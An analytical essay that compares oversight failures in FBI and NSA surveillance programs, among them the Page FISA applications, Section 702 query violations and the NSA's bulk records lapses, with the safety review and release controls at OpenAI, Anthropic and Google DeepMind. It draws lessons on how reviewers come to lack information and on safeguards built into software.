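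Stuart Evans, the Justice Department official who oversaw the Office of Intelligence, suspected that Trump's political opponents had paid for Steele's research. He kept asking about it, and the application eventually included a footnote telling the court that the FBI "speculates" that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit the campaign. But Evans still depended on the FBI team for the answer. The team later received clearer information that someone associated with the Democratic Party was behind the work, and the renewals left it out.

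The inspector general counted 17 significant errors and omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the renewals repeated those and added ten more. Several concerned evidence in Page's favor. The first application left out, for example, his statement to an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager he was supposedly acting as an intermediary for.

One of the most serious omissions came after the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key claims in the reports. In the next two renewal applications, the FBI did not disclose the contradictions. It told the court only that it had met the source to corroborate Steele's reporting further and had found the person "truthful and cooperative", which gave the impression that the interview had supported the reporting. Evans told investigators that if his lawyers had known about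 the contradictions, they might have discussed dropping the renewal.

The application went through more layers of review than usual, and several senior officials read it, including Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates. The extra reviewers all read the same incomplete draft. The inspector general found no evidence that Yates, the other Justice Department reviewers or the lawyer who drafted the application knew about the problems before it went to court.

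The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, or that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance. It also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. Some agents said they had not thought the missing information was significant, but that was for the lawyers and the court to decide. Their answer may be the most useful finding for anyone designing a review board, because it means an honest team can defeat the check by leaving out facts it considers unimportant.

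### "Not a source"

The altered email concerned a fact in Page's favor. Another US government agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. The public version of the review does not name the agency, but news organizations widely identified it as the CIA. Page had told the agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. The FBI's application cited his contacts with the same officer as evidence that he was working for Russia.

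The agency had given the FBI this information in August 2016. In late September the lawyer drafting the application asked the case agent directly whether Page had ever had such a relationship. The agent replied, incorrectly, that it was "dated" and "outside scope", and placed it between 2004 and 2007, when Page lived in Moscow.

In the spring of 2017 Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies. The FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the final renewal wanted a definite answer before he signed. An FBI lawyer emailed the other agency's liaison, who replied that, as far as the liaison recalled, Page had a past or continuing relationship with the agency. The liaison also pointed the lawyer to the information from August 2016.

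The FBI lawyer forwarded this reply, without his own questions, to the Office of Intelligence. The lawyer there answered, "thanks I think we are good and no need to carry it any further." But before sending the email to the supervisor, the FBI lawyer inserted "not a source", which made it appear that the liaison had denied the relationship. The supervisor relied on the altered version and signed. The inspector general's investigators were the first to discover the alteration.

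The unaltered copy of the email is more instructive than the forged one, because few people forge emails and no organization can design all its procedures around those who do. The Office of Intelligence had the liaison's real answer, including the reference to the earlier information, and still let the application go forward without mentioning the relationship. The FBI had held that information for ten months, and the supervisor could have asked to see it or called the liaison himself.

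### Twenty-nine more applications

An investigation of a presidential campaign might be a special case, so the inspector general opened a broader audit of the Woods procedures on the day the Page review came out. Auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications concerning Americans that the court had approved between late 2014 and 2019. They chose from more than 700 applications at those offices, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security (2020). The auditors used their judgment instead of picking at random, so the sample's error rate may not hold for the FBI as a whole.

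They reported their first results in March 2020. Four of the Woods Files were missing, and in three of those cases the FBI did not know whether anyone had ever made one. All 25 files that the auditors could read had problems, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. The court then ordered the government to work out how serious the errors were. FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications against the bureau's wider records, and the FBI took an inventory of its Woods Files across the country. By September 2021 the totals were as follows:

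| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors in the 29 applications that the Justice Department reported to the court | 209 |
| Of these: material errors | 4 |
| Of these: statement differed from the source document | 93 |
| Of these: wrong date | 42 |
| Of these: typographical error | 38 |
| Of these: no supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Of these: information attributed to the wrong source | 15 |
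| Further statements in the 29 applications that lacked proper support in the Woods File, though the FBI later found it elsewhere | 209 |
| Missing or incomplete Woods Files, among more than 7,000 applications | At least 183 |

The Justice Department counted an error as material if it could have influenced the court's finding of probable cause. One of the four material errors was in an application that reported a target's support for an organization but left out evidence that the target's remarks were meant to provoke the police. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's findings.

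In July 2020, when the Department of Justice (DOJ) had identified only two material errors, the FBI stressed that these were among thousands of facts. Its press statement added that the non-material errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General objected that 124 of the 201 non-material errors then known were not of these kinds. One error that the department classed as non-material concerned a target's travel. In the application, the target was returning from a country that worried counterintelligence officials, but according to the Woods File, the target had returned from a country on a different continent.

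The department's argument has some support. It found four material errors in 29 applications, compared with 17 significant errors in the four Page applications, which suggests that those four were unusually bad. But the department was assessing its own applications. The auditors also did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, which was the main problem in Page's case. The National Security Division did not begin checking a sample of applications for omissions until May 2020, almost 20 years after the FBI adopted the Woods procedures.

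The auditors criticized the supervisors most strongly. The supervisors had signed to confirm that every statement had support, but apart from the signatures, the auditors found almost no evidence in the files that anyone had checked. The supervisors had failed to catch more than 400 lapses. The inspector general recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the files, because people who work on a case and believe in it can easily assume that its facts are sound.

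The court then had the same difficulty with the repairs. In November 2020 the Justice Department told it that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods Files. An FBI official told the auditors that a file counted as "accounted for" even if a field office had just reconstructed it. The department did not tell the judges in its updates how many files had been reconstructed, and the auditors later found at least 179.

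Since July 2021, FBI case agents have generally sworn to the applications themselves, so the person who vouches for the facts now usually knows them. This makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it does not give the lawyers any new source of information.

### A search that ran without approval

NSA analysts could skip the second office's sign-off. In September 2021 the agency's inspector general reported that analysts had searched for Americans in Section 702 data with terms the agency's lawyers had not approved. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for changes to Section 702, later sued for the report and described it in *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*.

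The report covered searches from two months in early 2019. One analyst searched every day for several weeks before realizing that the lawyers had never approved the searches, then reported the mistake. In another case, an auditor noticed afterward that an analyst had searched outside the dates the lawyers had allowed. The government blacked out the total number of improper searches.

In a summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the second half of the 2021 budget year, the NSA Office of the Inspector General credits the agency with controls for both preventing and detecting improper searches. POGO therefore goes too far when it writes that the NSA "still failed to have a system in place" to prevent such violations. But the NSA had not finished building an automatic check that would warn analysts about a possible breach before a search ran, and one search tool failed to block certain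 searches containing terms the agency already knew belonged to Americans. The lawyers' approval therefore depended partly on analysts remembering to ask for it.

Defense One (2019) reported in July 2019 that the inspector general had found a necessary control missing, and that the NSA had already identified the problem and was working on it. ClearanceJobs (2022) reported that the agency aimed to have the pre-search check in place by June 2022, almost three years later. Improper searches rose 7.7 percent in the six months from that June, compared with the previous period, though this means little without the total number of searches.

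The NSA had dealt with seven of the inspector general's 13 recommendations before the report came out, and it appears to have completed the rest since. A spokesperson said the agency remained "fully committed" to independent oversight (The Hill, *Watchdog says NSA failed to follow procedures to protect Americans' privacy*). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded in 2023 that the NSA had relatively few violations and discovered most of them itself, so the problem was probably modest in practice. But a rule requiring approval is much stronger when the system blocks any search that lacks it.

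### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

AI companies have had similar trouble. By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new systems before release. Microsoft then tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker account of how Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi also cites a confirmation that the test took place without the board's approval.

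OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, did not hear about this from its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned it had approved only one. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel denied the allegations.

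If OpenAI did advise against the India test, Microsoft bears most of the blame. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and its own search engine, so it could reach users whether or not the safety board had met, much as the NSA's analysts could search without a lawyer. The account of the three enhancements is more like the Page case. The directors relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided, and Toner discovered the discrepancy only because she learned about the approvals another way.

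The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time of the release, discussed the dispute in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The video was shown in court in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

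According to AI Directory, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

This is one person's testimony about a former boss in a bitter lawsuit, and a misunderstanding could explain part of it. Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman said to Murati.

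If Murati's account is right, she was in nearly the same position as the FBI supervisor was in June 2017. Each had heard secondhand that another office had given a convenient answer. The supervisor accepted a forwarded email, but Murati asked the lawyer directly. Asking him probably took a few minutes, and it was the only reason the safety board reviewed the model.

### Who can stop a release now

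OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so the power to block a model lies with the company's leaders and its board of directors. In December 2023 OpenAI published a plan that let the board reverse the executives' decisions (Tong, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). In September 2024 Sam Altman left the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch until OpenAI has addressed the committee's concerns (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got the company to agree that the committee could halt a release.

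Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a decision that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made, so stopping a release would mean overruling the chief executive.

The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for a model that could give serious help to someone trying to cause harm. The company can put such a model on general release only after an "appropriate" governance body has found the argument adequate. On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group, because the body has to agree. But Google chooses the body, and the model's developers supply much of what the body reads.

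All three companies therefore have somebody who can say no, but it is much less clear how that person would learn of a problem missing from the file. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o in 2024, the Safety Advisory Group worked from a scorecard of risks, according to an article in the Sun Journal. An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the time for testing was tight. Leaders had sensibly agreed that if the tests showed anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. Still, people reading a scorecard cannot tell how rushed the tests were unless the testers say so.

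AI companies have one advantage over the FBI. An FBI case agent both pursues the investigation and assembles the evidence for it, whereas OpenAI gives the testing to a preparedness team that does not build the product. A review board could go further by reading the raw test results, questioning the testers without their managers in the room, and checking any claim about another department's view with that department. None of this requires the power to block a release, and Murati's call to Kwon would have worked as well if she had been only an adviser.

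The FBI record suggests that when a review board approves a model it should have stopped, the board will often have lacked crucial information. All 17 errors in the Page applications involved information that never reached the Justice Department's lawyers. That figure may exaggerate the pattern, since the inspector general deliberately did not question officials' judgment calls. But it supports a prediction about the first three cases after December 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a model despite a serious danger that someone at the company already knew about. In at least two of the three, the people responsible for the safety review will not have received the crucial information before they approved the release. A case counts only if a company admission, a court record or an official investigation establishes who knew what. If the reviewers had the information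 in two or more of the cases and approved the model anyway, the prediction is wrong, and the companies should shift attention from what their reviewers read to whom they appoint as reviewers.

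## What changed the FBI's searches of Americans' messages

The FBI's wiretap applications went wrong because reviewers never received crucial facts, but reviewers did see the problem with its searches of Section 702 data. Around 2016, reviewers at the National Security Division (NSD) noticed that more and more searches were breaking the rules, and for about five years neither their reports nor a court ruling did much to stop the violations. The share of searches that failed the legal standard then fell from 9.4 percent in 2021 to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024.

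The FBI's searches of Americans' messages offer the strongest evidence in the intelligence record that internal checks can change what people do. The fullest account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered when it renewed Section 702 in 2024.

### Three conditions for a search

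The FBI holds only a small part of what the program collects, covering about 3 percent of targets in 2025. Suppose soldiers overseas find an American phone number in a terrorist's phone, and an FBI analyst wants to search the collection for it. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence and have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some. The search must also avoid unrelated material, so the analyst should enter the number rather than the owner's common surname.

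Much of the FBI's noncompliance involved the requirement that searches be based on specific facts. Staff often searched people's names to see whether the bureau had anything bad on them, without a specific reason to think it did. Until 2024 the FBI, unlike the other agencies, could also search for evidence of an ordinary crime.

### Five years of violations

NSD found few serious problems in the first years after 2008. When violations began to climb, it attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. The FBI's batch search tool let an analyst run a long list of names or numbers under one justification, so one misunderstanding could produce thousands of improper searches. On one day in December 2017, the FBI ran 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers, according to The Daily Beast.

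In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI had broken the statute by not recording searches for Americans separately from other searches. The FBI also did not require its staff to write down why a search for an American met the standard, although the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center all required this. Because of the many improper searches, the court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* (2019) reproduces the opinion.

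The court's staff had explained the judge's concerns to the government in July, before the ruling, but the government's September amendments left the FBI's record-keeping unchanged. The government then appealed the ruling, and changed the procedures only after the appeals court upheld part of it in 2019.

From then on, FBI staff had to mark whether each search term identified an American. If it did, the system hid the contents of any messages until the user gave a reason. But the user could pick the reason from a drop-down menu of common scenarios, such as "subject of an investigation", without writing anything about the case. The FBI and the Justice Department also produced new training and guidance.

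The violations continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) describes a search for 133 people arrested around the protests of May and June 2020, and other searches for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department's National Security Division found that only eight of the search terms had close enough ties to foreign activity to qualify for a search.

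After an audit of searches from April 2020 to March 2021, the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches of FISA data outside Section 702. NSD also found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021. In over 90 percent of these, the user had marked an American's details as a foreigner's, which could keep the extra protections for Americans from being applied.

Training was unlikely to fix this while the FBI and NSD disagreed about what to teach. FBI staff had searched for the victims named in local homicide reports. NSD considered this a violation, but the FBI maintained that such searches were reasonably likely to find evidence of a crime. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient" and ordered the department to explain how it would ensure the standard was applied properly.

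### The changes, in order

The inspector general had to identify who was behind each reform, because Congress asked. The main ones were these:

| Date | Change | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Users choose a reason from a menu before seeing an American's messages; new training | The surveillance court |
| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it | Justice Department leaders |
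| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches | The FBI |
| Fall 2021 | Users write the reason in their own words | The FBI, after the court criticized the menu |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches on politicians and journalists | Justice Department leaders |
| June 2023 | Penalties that grow with each negligent violation | The FBI, after questions from Congress |
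| September 2023 | A lawyer must approve every batch; users write the reason before running the search | The FBI, partly after NSD found staff getting around the old rule |
| April 2024 | A lawyer or supervisor must approve every US-person query; the department must audit them all; searches only for evidence of a crime become illegal, with narrow exceptions | Congress |

The simplest change, made in 2021, was to the default setting in the FBI's main search tools. These tools searched many databases at once, including Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The designers had chosen this default so that agents would be less likely to miss a threat. As a result, many users broke the rules on searching Section 702 data without knowing they had searched it. After the change, users had to opt in to search that data.

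The FBI took three attempts to make users write a reason for these searches. After the menu, it introduced a free-text box, which users at first filled in after running the search but before opening the messages. Some found ways to read the results without writing a reason. One employee labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid having to give one. In September 2023 the FBI moved the box to the start, so a search marked as being for an American would not run until the user had filled it in.

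Under the June 2023 penalties, an employee who breaks the rules through negligence loses access to FISA data until completing more training. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for at least two weeks. After a third, the employee may lose access permanently. The FBI refers reckless or deliberate violations to its Inspection Division. By November 2024 it had judged more than 800 cases, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for possible misconduct.

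The 2024 law mostly turned existing FBI policies into legal requirements. Its biggest addition was a requirement for approval of every US-person query. The law would have allowed supervisors to approve these queries, but the FBI decided that only its lawyers could.

### How far the violations fell

In the year after the law took effect, NSD checked all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as US-person queries and found that 127 broke the rules, or 1.4 percent. They broke down as follows:

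| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| No approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Search broader than it should have been, usually because the user left out an approved limit | 13 |
| No approval from the deputy director for a search about the media | 7 |
| Written reason not good enough | 3 |

Only the 18 searches without enough facts resemble the violations of 2020. NSD also checked 10,667 searches, from 19 offices, that the FBI had labeled as searches for foreigners, and 149 of those broke the rules. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (March 2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for US-person queries, so the improvement seems to have lasted. None of these figures includes searches that staff ran through a filter tool, because the system did not record them.

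Among the searches that NSD reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022. The penalties and the law came later, so they cannot explain that first and largest drop. The new default, the approval of large batches, the free-text reasons and better training all took effect during 2021 and early 2022, and the inspector general did not try to separate their effects.

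The yearly rates are also not fully comparable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) explained in an April 2026 staff report that NSD used to review a limited number of offices over short periods, and even fewer offices during the pandemic, so one confused analyst could distort the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, the FBI's overall violation rate was 5.29 percent, but it would have been 1.61 percent without one person's mistakes.

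The opt-in default probably had a large effect, though a smaller one than the court thought. The FBI ran more than two million US-person queries in the three months to February 2021 and about 80,000 in the three months to November 2021. In April 2022 the court wrote that the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop. But PCLOB reports that almost all of the searches in the first half of 2021 came from several huge batches run by one person, who was looking for American victims of a Russian hacking operation. A fairer baseline is the year to November 2020, when the FBI ran about 853,000 US-person queries. It ran about 119,000 in the year to November 2022, a fall of 86 percent. Some of that fall must be due to the approval requirement for large batches, which began the same summer as the default. Still, the inspector general concluded that the default eliminated most of the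 accidental searches, and no other reform was aimed at them so directly.

Batch searches improved the most. The Justice Department's National Security Division found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch. The inspector general counted two batches after that change that failed the legal standard.

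The early results were weak evidence that approval by lawyers worked, because the FBI had almost stopped using the tool. Staff ran 153 approved batches between March and November 2022, but only one in the six months from September 2023. PCLOB later found that searches run in batches rose from 673 in the year to November 2024 to 3,486 in the following year, and NSD still found only a few violations. This evidence is more convincing, and it suggests that the approval rule works when people use the tool.

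Searches for evidence of a crime offer the clearest comparison between a rule on paper and one built into the software. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some of these searches. The FBI never applied for one, although the government reported several cases in which it should have. Since 2024, the software has blocked any search that the user says is only for evidence of a crime. If a lawyer decides an exception applies, technical staff run the search and pass on the results. The Justice Department has reported no improper searches of this kind since the 2024 law passed.

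That comparison has a weakness, since the law also changed from allowing most of these searches to banning most of them. The block works only if users are honest about their purpose. Some searches still continued, and PCLOB counted 1,081 using Americans' details in 2025, many apparently to find material that prosecutors had to disclose in criminal cases.

The software only partly enforces the rule that a lawyer must approve each US-person query. It prompts the user for the approver's name and the date, but the lawyer approves the query on a separate form. Of the 49 searches that lacked approval, 23 took place in the first two months, while people were getting used to the rule. In the seven media searches, the user had correctly written on the form that the deputy director had to approve them. The lawyer who signed the form didn't remind the user, who then forgot and did not mark the searches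 as sensitive in the system. The software could have blocked these searches if it had used the information on the form.

### Fewer searches, for better or worse

Most of the reduction in the FBI's improper searches for Americans since 2022 came from running fewer searches. Its US-person queries fell from 119,383 in the year to November 2022 to 57,094 the next year and 5,518 the year after, then rose to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of searches fell by a factor of more than 20, while the share failing the standard fell by a factor of about four.

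The decline in searches itself benefits the Americans whose messages are in the collection. The surveillance court wrote in April 2024 that the decline alone indicated that the FBI's practices had become less intrusive. A check that makes people ask whether they need to search at all may be working.

Several FBI and NSD officials worried, however, that agents had also stopped running searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, the audits and the fear of discipline. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail", or say that a search was not worth the trouble. NSD has also heard that some staff read through the messages instead of searching them, which is slow and may expose more of people's private lives than a narrow search would.

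The evidence for these fears is thin. Nobody has studied why the searches declined, and none of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. Since 2023, one mid-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including searches for foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work too heavy, and its agents liked having a record to protect them. But PCLOB describes a 2023 case in which searches on an American helped the FBI disrupt a possible attack on infrastructure. An agency cannot tell whether it has missed a similar case if it never learns which searches its staff decided against.

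The FBI could at least count the search requests it turns down. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, said he had refused several searches on politicians, journalists and similar subjects, partly because the FBI could get the information in less intrusive ways. The FBI keeps no record of such refusals, so the inspector general could not examine them. When the inspector general recommended keeping a record, the FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general pointed out that a spreadsheet would be enough.

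The findings also warrant caution because the inspector general did not check individual searches and relied on NSD's judgment of which were improper. That was reasonable, since NSD is independent of the FBI and had been exposing its violations for years, but any violations NSD overlooked would also be missing from the inspector general's findings. The review also covered only one year, when everyone at the FBI knew that Congress would soon decide whether to renew the program.

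### Voluntary, up to a point

The FBI deserves credit for requiring approval for batch searches before anyone ordered it to. It also chose to introduce the penalties, the free-text reasons and the final version of the written-reason rule. But each of these measures followed a complaint from NSD, the court or Congress, and the 2023 reforms came as Section 702 approached its expiry date. The FBI changed the default only after the Justice Department instructed it to, although the change took little effort, prevented a whole class of violations and could have been made years earlier.

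The pressure worked because outsiders knew what was happening. NSD's reports went to a court that could withhold its approval, and partly did in 2018. Even so, nearly three years passed between that ruling and the new default. The court had identified the right problem, but it left the FBI to design the first remedy, which was a menu.

### Safeguards that AI companies build in

AI companies have built some of their safeguards into software. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced that two people must authorize access to model weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are such large files that copying them out would take a long time and create unusual traffic, which the security systems can detect and block. This limit works even if an employee has forgotten the policy or never read it. Smaller AI systems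 called classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs during each conversation and block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post on the security of its research systems. More than one person has to approve access to the storage that holds model weights, and the permission expires after a set time unless someone renews it. Like the FBI's new default, expiry leaves employees without access if nobody acts.

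Most of these controls restrain outsiders, customers and individual employees. The rules that restrain the company itself depend much more on documents and meetings. People decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whether the tests were good enough, and whether to release it. Software cannot make those judgments, but it can check that somebody has made them. A company could set its servers to refuse a new model until the safety reviewers have approved that exact version with their own credentials. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was not subject to such a block.

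The FBI's experience suggests three practices for an AI company. The reviewer's approval should go directly into the system that releases the model, since a separate form allows the kind of mistake that produced the seven media searches. A model that nobody has classified should get the strictest treatment, because staff under pressure will choose the label that requires the least review. The company should also record what the reviewers reject and how often the classifiers block harmless requests. Otherwise it will be unable to answer complaints from engineers and customers that the safeguards are too burdensome, and it may loosen the wrong ones.

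The 2024 law requires the FBI to keep Section 702 data out of searches by default, so its managers can no longer simply switch the setting back. A company can usually change its built-in safeguards as easily as its written policy, and outsiders are less likely to notice a changed safeguard than a changed policy. Anthropic had to publish the new text when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, for example.

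If the FBI's experience carries over, retraining staff after a violation will often fail to prevent a repeat, and changing the software will usually succeed. By the end of 2028, at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will therefore disclose that its staff repeated a safety violation that it had previously addressed only with training or new written instructions. None of the three will disclose a repeat of a violation that it had addressed by changing a default setting or making the system block the action. The prediction fails if either part is false. A repeat despite a technical fix would be the more worrying result, because it would mean companies cannot rely on the kind of reform that worked best at the FBI.

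## Reporting one's own violations to an overseer

The surveillance court could press the FBI about its searches because the Justice Department kept reporting the FBI's violations to it. The court has judges, a small legal staff and the power to demand sworn answers, but no investigators who can inspect an agency's databases. *FISA Violations*, a critical summary of the court's opinions, says the judges cannot independently check compliance and must rely on the government to report itself. Judge Reggie Walton acknowledged in 2009 that the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor" the bulk collection of phone records.

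The government must report every breach of the court's orders and correct any false statement it has made to the judges. The court learns of a violation only after someone in the government realizes that an agency is breaking a rule and someone then tells the judges. Between 2009 and 2016 the court learned of four serious violations at the NSA, and each time the government was slow to recognize the violation, to report it, or both.

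### An alert list full of unapproved numbers

When the court approved bulk collection of phone records in May 2006, it let the NSA search the "archived data" only with a phone number that the agency had specific reasons to link to a terrorist group. This condition was the main protection for everyone else whose calls were in the archive.

The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day, its computers compared newly arrived records with the list and flagged any match. If the matching number already had approval, the system went on to search the archive, and if it didn't, an analyst could try to get approval. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had approval.

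The agency's lawyers had approved this arrangement. They took "archived data" to mean records already in storage, so the condition did not apply to records still arriving. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2 rejected this reading, which Walton said "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive its data, so under the lawyers' reading it could also decide when the condition applied.

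The court might have caught the problem within three months, because it required regular reports on how the NSA was applying the rules. But the first report, in August 2006, included the false claim that the NSA put a foreign number on the alert list only if the number met the court's standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the claim.

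DeLong and Hennessey (2016), in *Understanding Footnote 14*, give a believable explanation. John DeLong was the NSA's director of compliance from 2009 to 2014, and Susan Hennessey was an NSA lawyer. The operations staff noticed that the draft left out the unapproved numbers but assumed the lawyer had a legal reason, while the lawyer relied on them to catch factual errors. The technical staff understood the list best, but nobody asked them to check the draft. The NSA then copied the description into every later report until December 2008. Its inspector general suggested giving the court a description of the alert list, without noticing that anything was wrong with the list.

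The mistake came to light in one conversation on January 9, 2009, when NSA staff explained the list in detail to Justice Department lawyers. The lawyers asked for written confirmation immediately after the meeting. The NSA confirmed the account on January 15, and the department notified the court the same day. The agency tried to repair the list with new software, failed, and switched the list off on January 24.

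In the Department of Justice's reply to the court, *Memorandum of US* (2009), the government admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate and asked the judge not to rescind the order. By then Walton had other violations to consider. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved numbers without knowing which database they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. Two analysts then searched with another 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been running unapproved searches since May 2006.

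Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the search rule so often that this part of the safeguards "has never functioned effectively". He refused to accept new software as proof that the agency had solved the problem, because earlier fixes had failed. The FBI's success with a changed default setting may not generalize, because the FBI knew which tools searched the data, whereas the NSA acknowledged that in August 2006 no single person had understood its whole system.

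Even so, Walton let the collection continue, because the government had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. He barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each case, with an exception for imminent threats to life. That restriction lasted about six months. The NSA reported several more cases of mishandled data in September 2009, after finishing a full review of the program, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the litigation.

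### Five years of unauthorized internet records

The NSA had been breaking the court's orders on email and other internet metadata for even longer. The court first approved the collection program in July 2004 and limited the kinds of data the agency could take, but the NSA exceeded those limits from the start. The government later admitted that "virtually every" record the program produced included some data the court had not authorized.

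Throughout this time, the government assured the court that the NSA was collecting only what the orders allowed. The agency detected the problem only after completing an end-to-end review of the program on August 11, 2009. By then, the judges had been renewing the program for five years on the basis of a false description.

The government next asked to restart the program in an expanded form and to use the data it already held, whether or not the court had authorized the NSA to collect it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of July 2010, Judge John Bates granted part of the application and denied the rest. He would not approve the use of data that the government knew came from unauthorized surveillance, because using it would be a crime. The program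 ended in 2011.

### Bundles of messages

Less than a year after that ruling, Bates learned that he had also misunderstood a large part of Section 702. The NSA gets most of its Section 702 messages from internet companies. In 2011 it took about 9 percent of its internet messages directly from the cables and equipment that carry traffic between networks, a method it calls upstream collection. The court had believed that the upstream equipment picked up individual messages to, from or about a target.

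On May 2, 2011, the government explained in a "clarification" letter to the court that the equipment actually collected whole internet "transactions". A transaction might be one email or a bundle of messages traveling together. If a target's address appeared anywhere in a bundle, the NSA collected all of it, including messages that had nothing to do with the target. The agency had been doing this since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008.

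Bates spent the next five months trying to find out how many Americans' messages this involved. He sent written questions, met with officials, held a hearing and extended his own deadline three times. Nobody could examine all the data, so NSA staff reviewed a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million the agency had collected in the first half of the year.

Ten of the 5,081 bundles in the sample held at least one wholly domestic message, meaning one whose sender and intended recipients were all in the United States. The NSA estimated from this that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. But the reviewers had not checked whether the transactions containing only a single message, about 90 percent of all transactions, were domestic.

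When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court asked about wholly domestic messages among the single messages, the NSA looked again but did not produce an estimate. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among bundles. The court therefore calculated its own estimate in its *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011. Ten of 5,081 bundles, or 0.197 percent, contained domestic messages. Applying that rate to about 11.9 million single messages gives roughly 23,000 wholly domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

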